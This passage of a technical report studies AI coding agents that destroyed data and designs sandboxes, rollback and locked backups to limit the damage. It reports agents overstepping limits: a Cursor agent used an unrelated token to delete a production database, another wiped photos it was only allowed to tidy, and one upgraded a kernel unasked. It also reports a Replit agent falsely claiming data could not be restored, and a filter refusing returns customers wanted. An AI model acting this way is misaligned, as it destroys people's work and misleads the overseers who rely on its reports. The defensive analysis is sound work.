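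Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery directly. In one set of tests, an agent edited a text file, somebody else then made a legitimate change, and the system tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later work every time. A cautious method, which restored the file only if nobody had changed it since, kept the later work but left the agent's mistake in place. A third method compared the two edits and removed only the agent's when they were in separate paragraphs, but changed nothing when they were on the same line.

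Each result held for four versions of the file, which differed only in characters and line endings. The behaviour is therefore repeatable, but these results don't show how often such conflicts happen.

Database tests showed the same problem. If the agent creates a table, a colleague adds a row, and the system then undoes the agent's action by deleting the table, the colleague's row is lost. A check against the original state would still report a perfect recovery, because the database looks exactly as it did before the agent started. Saving the old values of a changed row worked better. The undo succeeded when somebody had since edited a different row, and it made no change when they had edited the same one.

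Even the registry's R1 label for Git commits had an exception. The usual undo worked for an ordinary commit, but when the agent had committed in the middle of merging two branches, the undo brought back the files and lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. Closing a browser tab was even less predictable. Reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered text from a richer editor.

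### POLAR's search for an inverse

Reversibility Classes look up a label someone has already chosen. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program to search for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed one. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. The program then works backwards from the proposed call, using these notes and the current contents of the database.

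Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the note. An inverse that works only under certain conditions also scores *w* if those conditions hold at the time. A compensating action scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the loss it leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee. An action that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.9, POLAR would allow a booking if cancelling it left a loss of 0.1 (a score of 0.81), but refuse it if the loss were 0.2 (a score of 0.72).

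Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks, but the two strongest did worse. Losses on the shop tasks reached 0.24. Many of the calls POLAR refused in the shop were for returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted.

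POLAR's gains may not come from its search for undo sequences. One variant accepted only exact inverses. The airline tasks have none, so this variant blocked nearly every change, yet its score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a benefit beyond blanket refusal. They also never ran the undo sequences, and the scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

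Both systems work best with tools that each perform one named action. Neither can determine what an arbitrary shell command will do, and a mistaken note in either could allow an irreversible action.

### Do the models hold back by themselves?

A model that avoids destructive actions leaves less for a filter to catch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes a test that places a user's own changes and data where the agent is likely to overwrite them, then measures whether the agent leaves them intact. A second score also requires the agent to complete the task.

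| Model | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The second column is needed because a model that did nothing would score perfectly in the first. The newer flagship, Sol, scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on avoidance. OpenAI says it had previously relied on extra cautionary instructions, and that it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. Overwriting somebody's work was still a common mistake for these models, but the test is adversarial, so the scores aren't failure rates for normal use.

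OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model, released in September, as significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour, a category that covers more than data loss. When OpenAI tested the models on difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

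These results suggest progress, but they come from the developer, and going beyond an authorised target is a different failure from deleting the wrong directory inside it. A week after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

### Which actions still need approval?

One position is that good isolation and rollback make most approvals unnecessary. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system built on this principle at Amazon. Its agents act without asking if the system can undo the action, or if a person has limited in advance what the action can reach. For example, the system saves a file's old contents before a file tool writes to it. The argument is partly that people can't supervise every step of a growing number of agents, and the approval figures from Claude Code support this.

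For other actions, a reviewer model with no tools gives a verdict. The agent can then keep the call, withdraw it or choose a safer route. L3M asks a person only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree after a limited exchange. It reviews every shell command by default, even one in a sandbox without a network, because it can undo only changes made through its own tools. If the host could also restore the whole machine, as in the web shop, most sandboxed commands could run unreviewed under the same principle.

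Limiting what an agent can reach protects less than being able to undo what it does. An agent with a credential that works only for the web shop's database can still delete every order. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that a permitted push to a Git server or a web request can't be undone, and that an agent can do damage without exceeding its authority.

The opposing position is that some actions must be stopped before they run because rollback can't undo them, such as leaking a password or deleting a volume along with its backups. Wu and colleagues found that YoloFS, which lets the agent undo file changes, didn't reduce harm on a benchmark that also includes leaks. Harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval at all. Anthropic has made auto mode the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

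The two positions agree about most individual actions. The number of approvals that rollback can remove depends mainly on the agent's job. An agent that writes code in a sandbox makes nearly all its changes where a checkpoint can cover them. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, where most of the attack-free runs were customer service tasks, saving copies of private files beforehand removed only one of the 1,904 approval points.

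Approval is also more useful for outside actions than for shell commands. A request to delete a volume can include the volume's name, the size of its data and whether any backup will remain, all of which a person can check. A prompt to approve `make clean` gives them almost nothing to judge, so a checkpoint on the host is the better protection there.

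## What has happened when agents damaged the systems they worked in?

On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car-rental firms. The agent sent a single request to the hosting service, and nobody reviewed it. This is the best documented of several public incidents in which an agent destroyed something it had legitimate access to. In some of these incidents the data was recovered, and the five conditions for recovery help explain why. Most of the accounts rely on the word of one or two people, who often have a stake in how the story is told.

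### PocketOS, April 2026

Crane, the company's founder, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to the account, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for another credential and found a token for Railway, the hosting company, in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete volumes.

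In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events and confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a single project, or one environment within it, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make these options obvious. A token limited to staging would presumably not have worked on a production volume.

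The agent used the token to call `volumeDelete`, and nine seconds later the volume was gone. Railway gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through its website, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But the volume's backups had disappeared with it, so he restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

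Press reports conflict on whether the data was recovered. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes the three months of data as permanently lost, which matches a post Crane wrote before the recovery. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) calls the restoration apparently complete. The later account is more credible because Crane and Railway, who had been in open dispute, now agree that the data was recovered.

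Both also say the restoration was complete 30 minutes after Crane and the chief executive got in touch. For the rental firms, the gap lasted from Friday afternoon to Sunday.

It isn't clear which kind of backup Railway restored. Abdelwahab describes backups that customers schedule and offsite "disaster backups" that Railway keeps even if a customer has scheduled none. He says the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the website. Crane had quoted Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. That warning was too pessimistic if Railway restored a customer backup, but if it used a disaster backup, the warning was right about the only copies Crane could see. In either case, at least one recent copy survived the agent's request.

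A checkpoint therefore predated the damage, covered the lost data, and still existed when Crane noticed. The restore path failed, since Crane couldn't reach the copy himself and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. The condition about outsiders also failed, because the payment company Stripe kept billing recent customers whose accounts no longer existed in the restored database. When Friday's data came back on Sunday, somebody presumably had to merge it with whatever the rental firms had entered since.

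#### The same request, eleven days earlier

On 13 April, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same call, apparently without an agent. In *Postgres volume lost*, the customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked whether Railway had any snapshot or backup from its own infrastructure. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread records no recovery. By Abdelwahab's description, Railway should have had a disaster backup of that volume too, and it may have had one that nobody looked for. The customer had also opened a second thread, where the outcome may have been different.

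Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), and Abdelwahab says the company now also delays deleting the backups. These changes would have spared PocketOS the disruption that weekend. They may not save a company whose volume disappears at 6 p.m. on a Friday if nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later.

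The delay also doesn't apply to deletions inside a volume. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad (2026) asked Railway to check its disaster backups after a database command had deleted a business's tables. A reply explained that the safeguards cover a deleted volume. Here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command, so there was nothing to roll back to without the customer's own backups. The thread doesn't mention an agent, but an agent with the database password could send the same command.

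### Replit, July 2025

Replit's agent builds and runs software in the company's hosted environment. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, wrote on X that the agent had deleted a database without permission, which it evidently had the access rights to do. The agent then told him the database couldn't be restored.

Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, told a reporter that checkpoints had reversed the loss and that the agent had made up its claim that they couldn't, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026). Replit then made the agent search the company's documentation before answering questions about recovery.

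If Purvis is right, the checkpoint was recent enough, covered the database, survived and was still available when Lemkin needed it. IT Brew doesn't report whether anyone outside had acted on the missing data. Recovery was still at risk because Lemkin had to start it and had been told it wouldn't work, a problem the five conditions don't cover. Replit's current defaults could make such a claim look true, because a rollback doesn't restore the database unless the user chooses to include it. Someone who tried an ordinary rollback and saw that the data was still missing might give up.

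PocketOS had a similar problem. In both cases the data existed, but the customer got wrong information about it, from the agent in one case and the hosting service's website in the other.

### Windows junctions, September 2026

The only evidence for the junction case is a Reddit post that has since been deleted. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who asked Claude Code to repair a collection of programs that analyse historical stock-options data. The developer told the agent to copy the relevant files, test the repairs on the copies and leave the originals alone. The agent could still write to the originals, and TechRadar mentions no sandbox.

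Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The eleventh rebuilt a "mirror", a set of files for testing, which contained 614 junctions (directory links) to the live files. When the agent cleared out the old mirror, its deletion followed these links and removed about 55,550 files in less than two minutes. About 7,300 of those were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were live.

The mirror was a reasonable precaution, but part of it was only a set of links to the originals, so deleting the mirror deleted those originals too.

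Git could not restore the files because the deletion had destroyed the stored objects that hold their contents and history. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of files but not rebuild them. Any work the developer had committed was saved in a checkpoint before the damage, but the checkpoint was within reach of the same deletion. The agent noticed almost at once and told the developer that it had broken something, so a copy elsewhere would have been easy to use. Commenters criticised the developer for not having one on a service such as GitHub. Some suggested file-recovery software or Windows' shadow copies, but TechRadar does not report a recovery by either method.

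It probably wasn't the first accident of this kind. yurukusa's *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters* lists an earlier GitHub issue in which a deletion followed junctions and wiped a Windows user's whole profile. It also lists a case from April 2026 in which Claude Code moved 1,500 files into a subdirectory and then deleted the directory above it. yurukusa distributes a tool for preventing such deletions, and the list reads partly as an advertisement for it.

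### A directory named `~`, November 2025

On 28 November 2025, a user reported in issue 12637 of Claude Code's public repository that the agent had created a directory named `~`. It later tried to remove the directory with `rm -rf ~`, which deleted the user's home directory instead. The agent was running with the user's permissions. Docker recounts the issue in a blog post that promotes its sandboxes, but doesn't list what the user lost or mention any backup. Its account isn't enough to settle any of the five conditions.

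People make this mistake too. *Becoming Homeless* describes how Hansen accidentally created a folder named `~` and tried to remove it with `rm -r ~`. Hansen noticed the error when the command prompted for confirmation about a write-protected file, but by then the home directory was nearly empty. A weekly backup was available. The agent's command included `-f`, which suppresses that prompt.

Other deletions of personal files from the same months had better and worse endings, and the difference was mostly whether a copy existed somewhere else:

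- In August 2025, fegome90-cmd (2025), in *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command ('rm -rf ~') During Development Session*, reported losing personal documents on a Mac to a command from Cursor's agent. No backups from Time Machine, the Mac's built-in backup program, were available.
- In October, according to Docker, Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had started a deletion at the root of a Linux system. The log showed thousands of refusals for system directories, while every file that belonged to the user was gone. The user had not switched off permission prompts.
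- In December, in the Mac case that Docker uses to advertise its sandboxes, the drive had already discarded the freed blocks by the time anyone attempted recovery. The deletion also took the store of saved passwords, so Claude Code could no longer log in to its own service.
- In early 2026, Anthropic's general-purpose agent Claude Cowork deleted at least 15,000 family photos while organising a desktop for Nick Davidov, an investor who had given permission to delete only temporary Office files. The deletion bypassed the Trash, but Apple's iCloud still held copies under its 30-day retention, and Davidov recovered the photos.

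Davidov's photos were still within the retention period, but nobody had chosen its length with agents in mind. The photos would have been gone if the family had looked for them six weeks later.

### A computer that wouldn't start, 2024

An older case involved no lost files. In September 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked an agent to find his desktop computer on the local network and connect to it. He had written the agent himself, in a few hundred lines of Python wrapped around Claude. The agent could connect without a password because his laptop held the right keys, and his account on the desktop could run commands as administrator.

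The session's log, *agent_log.txt* (bshlgrs, 2024), shows that the task was loosely set. The instructions told the agent to continue without help wherever it could and allowed it to install software without asking. The agent found the desktop, where the login message showed that 227 updates were available. It went on to check the disk space, run a test container, read the system log and then look for updates.

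In the post that Neowin reproduces, Shlegeris writes that he walked away and returned ten minutes later to find the agent upgrading the machine's software, including its kernel. The upgrade finished, but the machine wasn't using the new kernel, so the agent edited the settings of the program that loads the kernel. Shlegeris was amused and let it continue. The agent then restarted the machine, which failed to boot, according to The Register's report in Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*.

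According to the log, the harness cut off every command after 15 seconds, including one that was refreshing the list of available updates. This may help explain the failure. A kernel upgrade usually takes longer than 15 seconds, and interrupting one could leave the new kernel half installed, though none of the accounts establishes that this happened.

Shlegeris lost the use of the desktop, but probably no files. None of the accounts mentions a repair or a checkpoint. The harness on the laptop was intact but couldn't help, because it could connect to the desktop only while the desktop was running.

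### The cases against the five conditions

"Unknown" in the table means that the accounts don't settle the point.

| Case | Checkpoint before the damage | Covered it | Survived with its restore path | Still kept when noticed | No outsider acted | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 2026 | Yes | Yes, according to Railway | The copy did; the customer couldn't reach it | Yes | No | All data, after about two days |
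| Replit, 2025 | Yes | Yes, according to Replit | Yes, though the agent denied it | Yes | Unknown | The database |
| Junctions, 2026 | Yes, for committed work | Committed work only | No | No, the deletion destroyed it | Probably | Nothing reported |
| Directory named `~`, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unbootable computer, 2024 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | Probably | No repair reported |

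In the two cases with a confirmed recovery, a company other than the user kept the surviving copy. In the junction case, the history was on the same computer as the work, and the deletion reached both. This fits the argument for keeping recovery copies where the agent has no authority to change them, but three cases can't establish it, and the two recoveries were also the only cases in which a company's reputation depended on getting the data back.

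None of the five cases failed because the retention window was too short, but one described on Railway's forum did. The thread, *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, again doesn't mention an agent. The customer, mycal2, found that every restore produced an empty volume. Railway's staff eventually worked out that the rows had disappeared before the oldest remaining backup was made, so every backup was an accurate copy of an empty database. Staff recovered the records from the deleted data itself, which customers can't count on.

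### How far incident reports can be trusted

Nobody can tell from these cases how often agents damage their environments, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without damage or how many people kept quiet about damage. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by 29 April, according to Leib, while another 2026 report, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, received no replies on Railway's forum. In it, johanstivenrengifo wrote that the platform's integrated agent had been asked to look into a connection error and had deleted a database and its disk, with no backups. The AI Incident Database, which collects published reports of harm from AI, based its PocketOS entry on three such reports. A loss that no outlet covers is much less likely to get an entry.

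Successful rollbacks are even harder to see. A user who restores a database with one click has little reason to write about it, and Lemkin's recovery became news largely because the agent had said it was impossible. Suppose agents damage 1,000 databases and rollback repairs 950 of them. If half of the 50 users whose databases weren't repaired post about it, but only 1% of the others do, there will be about 25 public reports of failure and ten of success. A reader of those reports would conclude that rollback fails about 70% of the time, instead of 5%.

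The explanations agents give afterwards are also weak evidence, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible account whether or not it describes what led to the command. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Jacobs treats this answer as establishing what went wrong. The deletion request itself is better evidence, and Crane and Abdelwahab quote the same one.

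The cases provide the least evidence about isolation, because none of the accounts describes a sandbox between the agent and what it destroyed. OpenAI's investigation of the GPT-5.6 deletions provides some indirect evidence. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux says that the deletions most commonly happened with full access and no sandbox. That would be expected if sandboxes work, but also if most of the people who let agents run unattended had turned the sandbox off, and Sottiaux doesn't say how many had.

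## How can an environment be built so that losing it does not matter?

PocketOS and the Davidov family got their data back because another company happened to keep a copy that the agent hadn't destroyed. Developers can arrange for a copy to survive by making the sandbox disposable. The host builds the sandbox from a read-only image and frequently copies out anything worth keeping. When a command wrecks the sandbox, the host discards it and builds another. Live customer data needs more protection, because no image or build recipe can recreate it.

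### Replacing the sandbox instead of repairing it

System administrators sometimes call a server a pet if someone looks after it by hand and can't do without it, and they call interchangeable servers cattle. Anthropic describes the single container in which it first ran its managed agents as a pet. When a session got stuck, the engineers saw the same symptoms whether the harness had a bug, the network had dropped a packet or the container had gone offline. To find the cause, they had to open a shell inside the container, but it often held users' data, so in practice they couldn't debug it. If the container is replaceable, work can resume before anyone knows what went wrong.

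To build a replacement, the host needs a description of a working sandbox. In OpenAI's kit for building agents, this description is called the manifest. It lists the files, repositories, storage mounts, settings and user accounts that a new workspace starts with. If the web shop's agent changes the owner of every file or deletes libc, a new sandbox built from the manifest has neither problem.

The description of the environment should name exact package versions. Otherwise a rebuilt sandbox may differ from the one that was lost, and tests may fail for reasons unrelated to the destructive command. Storing a finished image avoids this, and recovery then doesn't depend on a package server being available.

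The harness can also be replaced if the session log is stored outside it. A new harness loads the log and continues from the last event. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* claims that the company can reconstruct a whole run from this log, which records every model call, tool call and result. But the log may not contain a file that a build script generated. Rerunning the logged commands might slowly recreate the file, but could also issue a refund a second time. Dong and colleagues tested a baseline that copied files back and replayed earlier actions. A restore took 14.2 seconds, with about half of that spent replaying the actions and 4% spent copying the files.

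It is therefore better to store files outside the sandbox and copy them into the new one. OpenAI's software can do this, and OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) states that losing a container doesn't have to mean losing the run.

However, a harness that resumes a run in the ordinary way after an accident may reconnect to the wrecked sandbox. According to OpenAI's guide, the software first looks for a live sandbox to reuse, then for the saved details of an earlier one, and creates a new sandbox only if it has neither. The saved snapshot applies only to a new sandbox, so the harness has to drop the old session before it can restore from the snapshot.

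The agent can also destroy the replacement container. If it doesn't realize that its last command caused the tool call to fail, it may run the same command again. The harness can reduce this risk by including that command in the error message and checking with a person after, say, the second lost container in an hour.

Separation cut the median time to first output in Anthropic's service by roughly 60%, because sessions no longer wait for a container before the model starts work. That comparison is with the company's earlier design, which started a container for every session, so a developer with one sandbox on a laptop probably won't see the same gain.

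### What has to leave the sandbox, and how often

The harness should record each event in a log outside the sandbox as it happens. It should log each command before sending it, so that if a command destroys the sandbox, the log ends with that command. The log should also hold the unique keys that prevent repeated requests.

Project files can leave less often, for example every ten minutes. Finished results, such as a completed report, should leave immediately.

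Developers can easily forget to protect an agent's notes and snapshots. OpenAI's software can keep notes from earlier runs to guide later ones, but by default it stores them in the sandbox's workspace, so they are lost with it unless the developer saves them. One example in OpenAI's guide stores snapshots under `/tmp` on the same computer that runs the agent's commands. That is fine for a demonstration, but a broad deletion might remove them.

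The host should make the copies itself, from a snapshot of the virtual disk, so that the guest needs no credential for the store.

Damage inside the sandbox can still spread to a copy outside it. If the agent deletes `src` and the host then runs a synchronisation tool that makes the copy match the original, the tool deletes `src` from the copy too. To prevent this, the backup store has to keep old versions when it saves new ones.

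Amazon's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes how the company's cloud storage service, S3, can keep multiple versions of a file and lock them. If the host uploads a damaged `project.tar` over a good one, S3 stores it as a new version and keeps the good one. An ordinary delete request returns a success code, but S3 only adds a marker that makes the file look deleted. A request to permanently delete a specific locked version fails.

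A restore program that requests the latest `project.tar` would therefore receive the damaged version or a file-not-found error. It has to request an earlier version by its identifier, and a developer under pressure needs to know that.

### Protecting what can't be rebuilt

#### Delayed deletion

Google's cloud storage keeps deleted and overwritten files for seven days by default, and nobody can permanently delete them during that time, according to Google Cloud. Anyone with the right permission can change this period, but Google Cloud's *Set and manage soft delete policies* says the change doesn't affect files already deleted. An agent that switches the feature off after deleting a folder therefore hasn't made the loss permanent, though it probably has if it switched the feature off first.

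The customer pays to store the deleted data. Google Cloud calculates the cost by multiplying the retention time by the amount deleted and the storage price. If a customer deletes 100,000 GB in a month, keeping it for seven days at $0.02 per GB per month costs about $460. If the web shop deleted 200 GB of old build files a month, keeping them for the same time would cost 92 cents.

Deleting the whole project can shorten this delay, because Google Cloud then keeps the project's storage for the shorter of the retention period and the project's own recovery period.

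#### Backups that nobody can alter

Object Lock has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete a locked version. AWS's website overrides the lock by default for these users, so it doesn't stop an administrator with that permission from deleting a locked version there. In compliance mode, no user can delete the version or shorten its retention period, not even the root user, who has full control of the account. The only way to delete the version before that period ends is to delete the whole account.

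AWS offers a similar lock for entire backup vaults at no extra charge. A compliance lock becomes permanent after a grace period of at least three days, during which a user can still remove it. After that, the customer must keep paying for every backup until it expires. A backup set to keep "Always" can never be deleted while the account exists, so a careless setting can cost money for years.

An air-gapped vault goes further by storing the backups in an account that AWS owns. According to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, these vaults always use compliance mode, keep each backup for at least seven days, and let the owner share the vault with another account, which can then restore the data.

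These descriptions come from the company selling the service, though the consultancy Cohasset Associates has assessed both locks for use under US financial record-keeping rules. Its assessment is some outside evidence that the locks are effective, but it doesn't show that a customer can restore a working shop from a locked backup. AWS warns that disabling a machine image can temporarily block a restore, even when the backup is locked.

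#### Separate authority over backups

The credential that can delete the live data shouldn't also be able to delete its backups. Withholding the permission to delete isn't enough. To pass AWS's compliance check *backup-recovery-point-manual-deletion-disabled*, a backup vault's policy must deny deleting a backup, changing how long it lasts, and replacing the policy itself. Someone who could change how long a backup lasts might make it expire tomorrow, and someone who could replace the policy might restore their own right to delete.

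Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, can require a second person to approve certain critical backup operations. A separate object called a Resource Guard controls these operations, and a vault's administrator needs permission on the guard as well as on the vault. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* requires a different user to own the guard. A vault administrator who holds any of three roles on the guard can approve their own requests, according to Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup*. For stronger separation, Microsoft suggests putting the guard in a second tenant, which is a separate organisation account with its own users.

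The drawback is mostly delay, because the second person has to be available. A developer who works alone can hold both logins and keep the second one off the laptop, so that an agent on the laptop can't use it, but then nobody checks the developer's own mistakes.

Strict separation can also lock out the owner. AWS describes backups that are safe in an air-gapped vault but inaccessible because somebody else has taken over the account. To keep them restorable, AWS lets a group of trusted people approve access from a separate recovery account, but somebody has to set up the group beforehand.

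#### Storage quotas

A quota limits how much a sandbox, or the program that copies its files, can write. Quotas matter more when the storage is locked, because the customer can't delete files uploaded by mistake. Suppose a fault makes the host upload 20 GB every ten minutes over a 60-hour weekend. The 360 uploads would total 7,200 GB. At $0.02 per GB per month, storing them would cost $144 a month until the locks expire.

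A quota is free to set but can block backups once the data has grown. For example, Railway refuses manual backups of a database volume when the data exceeds half the volume's size, so a shop with 6 GB of data on a 10 GB volume can't make one. The host should raise an alarm well before any quota is full and treat a refused backup as an emergency.

#### A copy with another provider

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends three kinds of backup for the database program Postgres. Two are Railway features, and neither survives the deletion of the volume or project. The third is a dump, a file from which any Postgres server can rebuild the database. Railway suggests a nightly job that makes a dump and uploads it to separate storage, which costs $0.015 per GB per month in Railway's buckets.

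Two details of that guide weaken the protection. It creates the storage bucket inside the same project, where the bucket may not survive the project's deletion. A store outside Railway, which the company mentions as an alternative, is safer. The guide also suggests having the backup script delete old dumps, but the script's credential could then delete all of them. It would be better to give the script permission only to add files and to have the store remove old ones by its own rule.

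A nightly dump can be almost 24 hours old when the shop needs it. The separation also disappears if one settings file holds the passwords for both providers.

### A complete design for the web shop

In the running example, one virtual disk holds the project, the relay and the checkpoints. The new design divides the shop's state by what it would take to recover each part. It also covers the live shop's orders and customer photos, which shouldn't be on the agent's machine at all.

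| Part | State | Where the recovery copy is | How often it is copied | Most that an accident destroys, if noticed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable | System programs, packages, relay, build output, invented test orders | Image on the host, with a spare elsewhere | When the image changes | Nothing but the time to rebuild |
| Restorable | Project files, Git history, agent's notes | Store on the host, then locked cloud storage | Every ten minutes, then hourly | Ten minutes, or an hour if the host is lost too |
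| Restorable | Session log | Host, then locked cloud storage | Every event, then hourly | The result of the command in progress, or an hour if the host is lost too |
| Irreplaceable | Orders | Continuous archive with the hosting company; dump with another provider | Continuously; nightly | Recent changes not yet archived, or a day if the hosting company's copies are lost |
| Irreplaceable | Customer photos | Versioned, locked storage; copy with another provider | On upload; nightly | Usually nothing, or a day of uploads |
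| Irreplaceable | Encryption keys and recovery logins | Offline, in two places | When they change | Nothing |

The host starts the microVM from the image, with no folder shared from the laptop, and copies in the latest project files. The harness and the log stay on the host. Every ten minutes, the host takes a snapshot of the virtual disk. A second small virtual machine reads the project from the snapshot, so that a corrupted file system can't crash the host's kernel. The host saves each copy of the project under a new name and never overwrites an older one. It runs its health checks on each copy, but also keeps the copies that fail. If a check fails, the host stops removing old copies and puts an S3 legal hold, which lasts until somebody removes it, on the recent locked ones.

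Each credential allows only what its holder needs:

- The agent has a login for the test database and none for any backup store. It can propose a change to the live shop, and the developer runs it.
- The host's upload program can add files to the locked storage but can't delete them, remove a legal hold or change the retention rules.
- The developer's usual login can restore backups. A second login, which the developer doesn't keep on the laptop, is the only one that can delete the live volume.
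- Nobody can delete a locked backup until its 30 days are over.

Suppose the agent starts overwriting the whole disk with `dd` at 10:27. The host detects the sudden growth in written data and stops the machine at 10:28. Nobody needs to find out which blocks were overwritten, because the host sets the damaged disk aside, starts a new microVM from the image and copies in the project files from 10:20. The agent loses about eight minutes of work, and the harness adds a note to the conversation explaining what the agent destroyed and which files it now has.

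Railway archives the live orders continuously. Postgres writes every change to a log before it updates its tables. Railway copies that log to storage, along with a full copy of the database each week and a smaller one each day. To return to 14:07, Railway creates a second database next to the first, loads the last copy from before that time and replays the log up to 14:07. The original keeps running, so the developer can compare the two and copy back only the damaged rows. The archive goes back roughly four weeks, but no further than when the developer switched it on.

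Railway's ordinary volume backups are less useful for finding out when damage began, because restoring one removes the newer backups. A developer who restores Monday's backup just to look at it would lose Tuesday's and Wednesday's.

The storage is cheap. If the compressed project takes 1 GB, hourly copies kept for 30 days add up to 720 GB, or $14.40 a month at $0.02 per GB. Daily copies would cost 60 cents, but losing the host could then destroy a day of work. Thirty nightly dumps of 5 GB each cost $2.25 at $0.015 per GB. Network charges are extra, and the developer's time to build and test the setup will probably cost far more.

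The host remains the weakest part because it controls the sandbox, the harness and the nearest copies. The locked copies are a backup in case an agent tool running on the host damages all three.

### A recovery drill

A backup that nobody has restored is unverified, as Railway puts it. The same applies to the rest of the design, so the developer should damage copies of the environment on purpose and check whether they recover.

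Each test needs a new copy of the sandbox with no shared folders, no real credentials, no physical disks and no route to the live shop. Tests of the management interface need a separate account with the hosting company that contains only invented data. The developer should confirm from the host which machine the command will damage, because the easiest way to cause real damage during a test is to type the command in the wrong window.

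| Class of damage | What to do to the copy | How the host should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive deletion | Delete the project; on a second copy, delete from the root directory | Missing files in the next snapshot; failed commands |
| Ownership or permission change | Give every file to the web server's account | File owners differ from those in the image |
| Raw write | Overwrite the virtual disk | Written data grows suddenly |
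| Boot settings | Remove the kernel file, wait an hour, then restart | The machine doesn't come back |
| Relay or network | Stop the relay; on a second copy, block its connection | No reply, although the hypervisor reports a running machine |
| Exhaustion | Fill the disk; on a second copy, use up the memory | Alarms on disk and memory use |
| History or backups | Delete the Git history, then try to delete a locked test file | Missing history; a refusal in the storage service's log |
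| Management interface | Delete a test volume | A volume is missing from the account's list |

A further test should change data without breaking anything, for example by halving every price in the test database. This shows whether any check examines the data itself. If none does, the shop depends on customers to report such errors, and the developer can set the retention period accordingly.

The program that causes the damage shouldn't inform the host. To measure how much work is lost, a script can add a numbered line to a project file and a numbered order to the test database every ten seconds. After the restore, the highest surviving number in each shows how far back it was restored. If the two restore points are more than a few seconds apart, the files and the database don't match.

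Suppose the last copy of the environment dates from 14:00, a command damages the environment at 14:08, the host notices at 14:11, and the agent can work again at 14:15. The host took three minutes to notice the damage and four to restore the environment. The agent lost the 11 minutes of work it did between 14:00 and 14:11, including anything it did after the damage. The developer should run each test just before a copy is due, when the agent has the most work to lose.

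For the database, Railway's guide describes a drill that restores a dump into a scratch database, compares its row counts with production's, and records how long the restore took and how old the dump was. But the drill creates the scratch database on the production server, so it doesn't test whether the shop can recover without that server. It also ends with a command that deletes a database by name, and a wrong name could delete the live one. A disposable server is better for both reasons. The guide takes its row counts from Postgres's running statistics, which are estimates, so an exact count is better for the important tables.

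The developer should decide on limits beforehand, such as five minutes to notice, ten to restore and 15 minutes of lost work. A drill has failed if it exceeds a limit, and also in any of these cases:

- The restore needed something from the damaged machine, such as a key, a program or the relay.
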